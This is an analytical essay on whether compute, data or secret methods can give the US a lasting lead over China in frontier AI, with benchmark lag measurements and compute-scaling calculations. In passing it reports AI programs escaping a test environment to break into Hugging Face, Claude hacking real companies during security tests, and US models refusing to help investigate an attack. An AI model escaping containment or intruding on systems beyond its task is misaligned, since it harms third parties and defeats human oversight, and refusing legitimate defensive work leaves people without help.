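# Compute, data and secrecy as sources of a lasting national lead in frontier AI

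## What states compete over, and what makes a lead last

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry, translate a contract and work through a long task on a computer. American companies currently build the best ones, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Both governments treat that gap as a matter of national power. How long it can last depends on whether it comes from the computing power that a country's companies have, the data they hold or the methods they keep secret.

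### How companies make a frontier model

A trained model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its *weights* or *parameters*. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of small calculating units that loosely resembles the neurons of a brain. The developer runs examples through the network, and after each mistake a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next output.

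The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, describes how developers build a leading AI system. They first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet and remove duplicates and harmful material. During *pretraining*, the network processes all of this data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any task. *Post-training* makes the base model useful by training it further on chosen examples, on people's ratings of its answers, and on mathematics or programming problems where software can check the result. This stage needs less computing than pretraining but much more human labour. Since early 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models bigger.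 Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The company then deploys the model, making it available to customers or its own staff. Running a trained model is called *inference*. Most leading American developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Developers of *open-weight models* instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model however they like.

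Cain (2026), in *China has subverted the AI race*, describes a case where the difference mattered. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that two of its programs had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading American models to reconstruct the attack, but the models refused. The training that stops them from helping with a hack can also stop them from investigating one. The team instead downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

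A developer can also acquire a model's abilities without its weights through *distillation*, which means collecting the answers of a strong "teacher" model and training a "student" model on them. Some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 examples. The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, because it requires an existing teacher, but it does spread abilities quickly, even from models whose weights are secret. Developers also routinely use distillation on their own models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), trains separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields and then distils them into a single model.

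### Compute, data and algorithms

Computer scientists have long sorted the ingredients of machine learning into computing power (*compute*), data and algorithms. Ben Buchanan named these the "AI triad" for policymakers in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Buchanan writes that "machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data," and gives OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as an example. Its engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed an algorithm with around 175 billion parameters that predicts the next word, and ran it for days on high-performance computers.

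"Algorithms" here covers much more than code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, uses the term *algorithmic insights* for techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, or cheaper to build or run. Examples include a network design, a new way of cleaning data, and a tuning trick that fits into a few sentences. An *algorithmic secret* is an insight that its owner has not made public. Its *shelf life* is how long it keeps its value before someone rediscovers it, leaks it or comes up with something better.

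The gains from better methods multiply those from more compute. If a new method reaches the same result with half the arithmetic, each chip can do the work of two. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. A company with a tenth of its rival's training compute would need methods ten times as efficient to catch up.

### Measuring compute

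*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. A simple rule gives a decent estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who counted the operations. To make a prediction from one token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so that is 2. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, which adds 4. (The rule ignores some of the cost of handling very long texts.)

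Many recent models have a complication. In a *mixture of experts*, each token passes through only a few parts of the network, and for these models Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to that research group's database, counts only the parameters in the active parts. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. So:

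6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would make the estimate more than thirty times too high. Even a correct estimate leaves out post-training and all the experiments and failed attempts before the final run.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count capacity in *H100-equivalents*, named after an Nvidia data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines a chip's H100-equivalent value as the number of 8-bit operations it can theoretically perform per second, divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two-thirds of an H100. The measure excludes memory and the speed of the links between chips, although both matter in practice.

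Chips in large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent of their theoretical peak speed. At 40 percent, and with all the arithmetic in 8-bit form, 10,000 H100s could pretrain DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about two weeks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total at more than 15 million. Most of that capacity is not used for final training runs. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 was *inference compute*, which runs finished models, and the other half had to cover research and experiments as well as training.

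### Why a contest between companies is a contest between states

Private companies build these models, and some, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all their chips from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. States still compete over the models because they can be useful to armies, police forces and intelligence services.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains at length why a lead matters, though Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tighter controls on them. China's military already buys commercially developed models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Surveillance and repression used to require many human enforcers, and capable AI may remove that limit. AI also speeds up research on semiconductors and biotechnology, so a lead in models could bring advantages in those fields too. The company's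 best example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them together into an attack without human help. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure. If a state can deploy a new capability within weeks, as Anthropic expects, then a lead of a few months is useful even if the rival catches up.

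The US government uses even stronger language in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which begins, "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The government can also make private companies part of that race. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. In June 2026, as Cain reports, an export-control order suspended access to Anthropic's newly launched Claude Fable 5 until the start of July. That November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after firing him. The board explained that it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the affair. The Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into chips and AI.

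States compete over more than who has the best model. Anthropic names four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. It ranks capability first because it drives much of the rest, but concedes that a country with slightly worse models could come out ahead by adopting them faster. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities are pushing Chinese developers to compete in other ways as well.

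### A lead and a lasting lead

A country leads if its companies are ahead now. The usual measure is the *lag*, the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. A lead is *lasting* if the leader stays ahead while a determined rival tries to catch up. Calling the contest a "race" obscures this difference because it implies a finish line, and Anthropic points out that there isn't one.

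A state can stay ahead by holding something its rival cannot get, but it can also stay ahead if the rival gets everything late. Suppose each new method takes six months to reach the rival, and the leader keeps finding new methods at the same pace. The rival then stays six months behind, even though no method remains secret for longer than that. This kind of lead is fragile, because a leader that finds nothing new for six months loses it entirely.

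A resource can give a state a lasting lead only if it adds substantially to AI capability and is hard for rivals to buy, build, rediscover or steal. The transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, adds a great deal to capability, but its inventors published it and anyone can use it. An archive of data that no rival could copy would also give no lasting lead if models trained on it turned out no better than others.

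Nuclear weapons are the standard comparison. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and researcher at West Point, observes in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute that the physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, yet only nine nations have ever built a bomb. Enriched uranium did not spread the way the ideas did. Dotterrer doubts that AI will follow this pattern, because its methods spread through papers and open-weight models within months or even weeks, and its materials are commercial goods that a government cannot intercept as it would fissile material. Anthropic disagrees about chips and credits export controls with holding Chinese developers back.

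I would expect two such different conclusions to start from different premises, but they mostly don't.

Neither Dotterrer nor Anthropic expects discoveries alone to keep a country ahead, and both consider compute very important. They disagree about whether a government can keep a rival from getting chips.

### What only one party can use, and what anyone can copy

Chips and electric power are what economists call *rival* goods, because while one company is using a chip, nobody else can use it. Data, methods and weights are *non-rival*, since copying them doesn't stop the original holder from using them.

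An owner can sometimes exclude others from a resource even when it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A secret recipe is an example, for as long as it stays secret. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rates how easily an owner can exclude others as high for compute, medium for data and trained models, and low for algorithms. Patents, contracts and criminal law help somewhat, but much less across borders. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Researchers are harder to classify, because a person can work for only one laboratory at a time but takes non-rival ideas along to the next.

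Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model at once if they have the chips to run it. Stealing a method gives them what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage", meaning they can use it to train one generation of models after another, but only if they have the compute, data and engineers.

The two kinds of goods also differ in how easily their owners can detect a loss and recover from it. If someone steals ten thousand chips, the owner can see the empty slots. An intruder who runs calculations remotely on a data centre's chips uses power and computing time, which the owner can monitor, and the owner regains full use of the chips by expelling the intruder. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and expelling the intruder does not bring the copy back. The weights of a model like V4-Pro, with most of its 1.6 trillion parameters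 stored at 4 bits, take up roughly a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Methods can leak with even less of a trace, because server logs don't record conversations. Experts at a workshop for the RAND study, which grades defences against such losses on a five-level scale, said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

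Even simple break-ins can go unnoticed. Cain writes that when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security tests in July 2026, it found three in which Claude had hacked into a real company, by means as crude as guessing weak passwords. Two of the three companies did not know until Anthropic told them. Three cases is a very small sample, and the developers of frontier models presumably watch their systems more closely than most firms do. But a thief who is after weights or methods would also try harder to avoid detection.

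If a company's secret method leaked, the first sign would often be a rival improving faster than expected. That sign is ambiguous, because the rival may have stolen the method, found it independently, distilled it from a public model's answers, or bought more chips. A government can count its own chips, even if it misjudges how many a rival has, but it has no comparable way to check whether its companies' secrets are still secret.

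## How far ahead the leader is

Researchers compare models by testing them on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with fixed scoring rules. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

To turn points into a lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and finds the last date when the best American model was no better. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. Repeating this for every day from 2023 to December 2025 gave an average lag of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old. No Chinese model led the index at any time.

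The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. In Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, the best Chinese model on 15 July was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, whose level American models had passed seven months earlier. The next day Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. By 1 September it was back to almost six months. Measuring on a release day therefore gives a smaller number than Epoch's average over all days.

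Applying Epoch's rule to the September scores gives these lags on the day of release:

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | US models passed this level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 17 December 2024 | 1.1 months |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | 16 April 2025 | 3.3 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 7 August 2025 | 5.7 months |
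| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 11 December 2025 | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |

The figure for DeepSeek-R1 is below Epoch's published minimum of four months, presumably because Epoch has since revised the scores. These lags are all imprecise. Kimi K3's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points, which alone would allow a lag of just under three months to just over five.

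In May 2026 Epoch AI also estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months. This is close to a national comparison, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed. The lag is shorter partly because Epoch used a more lenient rule. It refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the refits. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is about seven months of progress and the four-month and seven-month figures describe much the same distance.

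### Public and hidden tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) took its method from exam statistics, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and

probability that model *i* solves task *j* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

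CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and each additional 200 points of ability roughly triples its odds of solving the task. V4-Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

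In DeepSeek's own report, V4-Pro looked only two months behind, about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. That result differs from CAISI's mostly because of the choice of tests. On well-known public tests, V4-Pro was close to GPT-5.5, with 97 percent against 100 on a mathematics competition and 90 against 96 on graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, an unpublished test where the model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On abstract puzzles from a set that few outsiders have seen, V4-Pro scored 46 and GPT-5.5 scored 79. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not have picked them afterward to make DeepSeek look bad.

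One likely explanation is that developers tune their models to the benchmarks they can see, and Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests. I doubt that tuning explains all of it, because V4-Pro did just as badly on hacking challenges that CAISI drew from a university's training platform, scoring an estimated 32 percent against 71. These tasks are also long and difficult, and weaker models may fall further behind on such work.

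Epoch's September scores place V4-Pro just below GPT-5, consistent with CAISI's finding. Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4-Pro, scores nearly two points higher and is only five months behind the frontier. The two models' confidence intervals overlap, so this ranking could be wrong. Still, eight months may be a better estimate of DeepSeek's lag than of China's.

### Percentages

The press often gives the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That figure comes from leaderboard ratings, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, about 40 points more than the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0. If the ratings work like chess ratings, a model with a 40-point lead would win about 56 percent of head-to-head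 comparisons. The 2.7 percent figure means very little, because the zero point on such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any of the predicted results.

Other percentage estimates of the gap have been falling. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence measured an average gap of 10 to 15 percent over the preceding year, then 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 percent. The same month, the Korean article *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, three points behind the best American model.

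These numbers reflect real progress, but a percentage gap also shrinks as both sides approach the top of a test. V4-Pro scored 90 percent on the science questions, or nine right answers for every wrong one, and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent, or 24 for every wrong one. A six-point gap between 44 and 50 percent would reflect a much smaller difference in ability.

The same gap in points can also mean a different number of months, because the pace of progress changes. When Kimi K3 came out, it was about 5 ECI points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That is a little over four months of progress at the current pace of 14 points a year, but it would have been about ten months before September 2024, when the frontier was gaining only 6 points a year.

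Two broad indices can also give different lags for the same model. Kimi K3 ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Fable 5 was then five weeks old, so Epoch's rule would give a lag of five weeks on that index, compared with 4.4 months on Epoch's own. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded to Kimi K3 with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Part of the difference between the indices may come from which versions of a model they include. Epoch counts the "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models, which use more computing on each answer. Leaving those out would cut Kimi K3's lag on Epoch's index to under three months.

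Moonshot's own tests gave a mixed picture too. Across the 35 benchmarks that the company published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

### Hacking

A model can be close to the frontier on a broad index and far behind in one skill. In late 2025 CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking half a point behind GPT-5 on a test of general knowledge, but 33 points behind on a hacking test. Kimi K3 showed a similar pattern in July 2026.

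*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. They gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and asked it to turn each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). These scores include credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the best American models achieved it in an average of 20 of 41 attempts.

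The institutes also tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which normally block such requests, so the comparison measures what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get them to do. Capability is the right thing to compare in a contest between states. However, the results were preliminary, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on the V8 test.

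The scores of 32 and 76 percent also don't measure how far behind Kimi K3 was in time. UK AISI estimates this lag directly by looking for an older closed model that performs equally well. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, matched Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with a closed model four months older on 70 short tasks. On long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched only a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them and could not tell whether models got stuck for lack of hacking skill or endurance.

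There was good reason to expect the lag to grow after that. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever measured, and it warned that its July estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model matched Anthropic's June model on three new and better-defended simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest one. The institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held" as both sides became more capable.

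### What the tests miss

Outsiders can usually test only the models that companies release. In the forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a user calculates that Kimi K2.6 was less than two months behind US models by release dates, but about six months behind counting Mythos, which Anthropic already had internally in February 2026. The six-month gap is the relevant one if a government can use its companies' unreleased models.

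Chinese companies can also hold abilities back. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing its weights. The downloadable version may therefore understate what Moonshot can build.

The lag could also start growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen it to nine months.

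### Does a steady lag mean a durable lead?

In the table above, the lag at release stays between 4.4 and 5.7 months throughout 2026. The lag would be this steady if the follower got each American discovery a few months late, or if it worked entirely on its own with fewer resources that grew at the same rate as the American ones.

A change in the leader's pace would help distinguish an independent follower from a copier. If American progress stopped, an independent follower would catch up and then pull ahead, while a pure copier would catch up and stop. American progress hasn't stopped, but its speed more than doubled in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. A rival that continued at its old pace would have fallen further behind, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, within months. Chinese developers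 had sped up too, which suggests that both sides were using similar methods, though the Chinese developers may have worked them out for themselves.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. If so, copying does not easily explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's later success. Maier reports that Moonshot had given the new model substantially more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. I think this is some evidence that Moonshot can build a skill it cannot copy, but it is not conclusive, because the tests on simulated networks and V8 flaws measure different skills.

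The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Seven months of progress was 3.5 ECI points at the pace before September 2024 and is about 8 points now. A state worried about a rival's hackers would care more about the gap in points than the lag in months.

### Converting a handicap into a lag

A simple formula connects resources to time. Suppose the follower has effective compute *C* today and the leader has *k* times as much. If the follower's effective compute grows *G*-fold every year, then after *T* years it has *C* × *G*ᵀ. It reaches the leader's present level when

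*C* × *G*ᵀ = *k* × *C*, so *T* = ln(*k*) / ln(*G*)

As an example, suppose that American companies hold 72 percent of the world's AI chips and Chinese companies 10 percent, so that *k* = 7.2. Suppose also that training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add a factor of three, so that *G* = 15. Then

*T* = ln(7.2) / ln(15) ≈ 1.97 / 2.71 ≈ 0.73 years

or about nine months. Doubling the handicap to 14.4 would add only three months. Faster growth makes the lag shorter, because a rival that grows quickly soon reaches any fixed level.

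The growth rates in this example are round assumptions, and at least one Chinese developer's training compute has grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, released in December 2024. V4-Pro, released sixteen months later, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per training token. DeepSeek's training compute therefore grew about 2.2-fold a year. With the same threefold gain from methods, *G* falls to 6.7 and the lag rises to just over a year.

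The formula also assumes that equal effective compute gives equal ability, and that both sides grow at the same rate. If the leader grew 15-fold a year and the follower only tenfold, *k* would grow by 50% a year. The lag would start at about ten months and widen by two months each year.

The weakest assumption is that national chip totals can be used to estimate how much compute goes into one model. Companies divide a country's chips among themselves and use many of them to serve customers. If five American developers shared the 72 percent equally and two Chinese developers shared the 10 percent equally, each American developer would have only 2.9 times as much compute as each Chinese one, and the lag would be under five months. The ratio between actual training runs can also be larger than the ratio between countries. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative,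 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking. That 16-fold difference would mean a lag of about a year.

The formula also converts a lag into a handicap in effective compute. At *G* = 15, a four-month lag corresponds to a handicap of about 2.5, and an eight-month lag to about 6. Both are below 7.2, so if the assumed chip shares and growth rates are roughly right, Chinese developers are doing better than expected from their country's share of chips.

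## How much of frontier performance comes from compute

Chinese developers may be doing better than their share of chips predicts because they use their chips unusually well, or because chips matter less than the formula assumes. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tried to separate the effect of compute from the effect of a developer's methods by comparing 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

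They concluded that compute dominates at the frontier and that methods matter more below it. This explains several years of growth fairly well, but it explains the gap between two rivals at a single date less well.

### The regression

Each model's score comes from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation:

ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

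Here *y* is the share of questions that model *i* gets right, after a correction for guessing, and the left side is the log-odds of a right answer. A score of 50 percent means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. On the right side, β₀ is a constant, and:

- *c* is training compute.
- δ is a bonus for the period in which the model came out. It is the same for every developer, so it captures methods that the whole field picks up.
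- ν is a bonus for the developer, the "secret sauce" of the title.
- ε is whatever remains, and belongs to the individual model.

The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. For a model that starts at 50 percent, the odds rise from 1 to e^0.79 ≈ 2.2, and the score rises to 2.2 / 3.2, or about 69 percent. Another tenfold increase takes it to 83 percent. For a model that starts at 95 percent, one tenfold increase raises the score only to 97.7 percent.

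The coefficient β can also convert the other terms into compute. A bonus of δ has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). Models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) had a bonus of 0.692 over models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). A developer in the first period would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.692/0.789)) to get the same score as one in the last. The bonus for the middle period was already 0.702, which would mean that shared progress stopped around mid-2024, but the margins of error are wide enough that it may have only slowed.

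Developers' efficiency advantages vary more. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft 60.5 times as much. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

Microsoft did not have the best models in this period, and its high factor has more to do with small models. The published coefficient for OpenAI gives a factor of about 10, but its standard error allows anything from 0.2 to 550, so the regression does not show whether OpenAI had any secret sauce.

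### From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5

The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 percent. The best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 percent and, by the estimate used, took about 5,000 times as much training compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed +2.9, more than the whole rise, while shared progress contributed +0.7, the change of developer +0.3 and the individual models −1.3. GPT-4.5 scored lower than the regression predicts for its compute, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that many people found it disappointing.

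Mertens and colleagues also report the share of each model's performance that compute explains, which is 77 percent for Llama 2 and 88 percent for GPT-4.5. They summarise this as 80 to 90 percent at the frontier. These shares depend on the amount of training compute chosen as the zero point. The published figures fit a zero point of roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP, the compute used for a toy model. Starting from a larger model would change the shares, so the contributions to the rise in performance are more informative.

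Below the frontier, methods contributed far more. The compute a major developer needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold over the period, or about 8,000-fold if small developers are included. A follower can therefore reproduce an old frontier model with far less compute, but Mertens and colleagues doubt that any company or country can stay dominant at the frontier without more compute than its rivals.

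Compute looks overwhelming in this comparison because it grew 5,000-fold, while methods gave factors of about ten. The compute gap between an American and a Chinese developer at any given time is much smaller, with plausible estimates from about 3-fold to 16-fold. A 16-fold gap lowers performance by 0.95 log-odds, equivalent to a drop from 72 to 50 percent. Differences in efficiency between developers, or between two models from one developer, can easily be that large. A follower with good methods can make up such a gap once, but must find further savings if the leader's compute grows faster than its own.

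### Doubtful compute figures

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for it and 15 other models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they warn that these are very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is probably too high, because a hundred thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed would take 19 months to do that much computation.

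The main result holds even if the estimate is ten times too high, because compute still contributes 2.1 of the 2.5 log-odds, assuming the same coefficient. If the estimate is a hundred times too high, compute contributes about half.

Mertens and colleagues checked their result by repeating the analysis without the 16 models, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. They report that compute still dominates. But they put DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, a figure based on all 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, and counting only its 37 billion active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 18 times lower.

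The correction reverses the result for this pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which accounts for a gain of roughly 0.5 log-odds. Its score of 73.2 percent is 1.8 log-odds higher than Llama 2's, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came from something other than compute. The same miscount probably helps explain why DeepSeek has the lowest efficiency of any major developer in the study.

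Extra compute also seems to improve performance less among the largest models. For the 61 largest from major developers, the coefficient is 0.47 instead of 0.79, and shared progress is about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Both estimates support this, though they are rough because there are so few models.

### What the regression leaves out

The data end in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they didn't know how much compute those models use when answering. With the ten included, frontier progress appeared somewhat less dependent on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

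Since then, developers have put much more into reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. A regression on pretraining compute would attribute all of those gains to methods. That would also be misleading, because reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt each task many times, which uses a lot of compute. The regression is therefore of little use for estimating how much a rival with few chips would lose at this stage of training.

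A single exam is also a narrow measure of ability, so Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on difficult mathematics problems. Compute explained 73 percent of the best model's performance. Shared progress rose to 11-fold, and the spread between models from the same developer rose to 186-fold. Developers can apparently gain a lot by focusing on one subject.

The developer bonus covers everything that a company's models have in common, including good data, skilled engineers and larger models used as teachers, and not just the secret methods that the term "secret sauce" suggests. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, learned heavily from synthetic data, which is text written by other models. The compute spent on a teacher does not count towards the student's total, so training a student on a teacher's output, known as distillation, looks like efficiency. The source of the bonus matters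 a great deal for a national lead, because a rival can copy a public method at once but may have no access to a good teacher.

### How fast methods improve

The estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word of a text. They started from a scaling law in which prediction errors fall as parameters and data grow, and let each parameter and each piece of data count for more each year.

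Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods reduced the compute needed about 22,000-fold, while the compute used grew about a million-fold. They attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to compute. This agrees with the finding of Mertens and colleagues, though Ho and colleagues covered a longer period and used a different measure.

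Later estimates of the yearly gain are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, found a gain of about sixfold with its main approach. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, including post-training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. But the threefold estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and one critic calculated that this could have made it as much as nine times too high.

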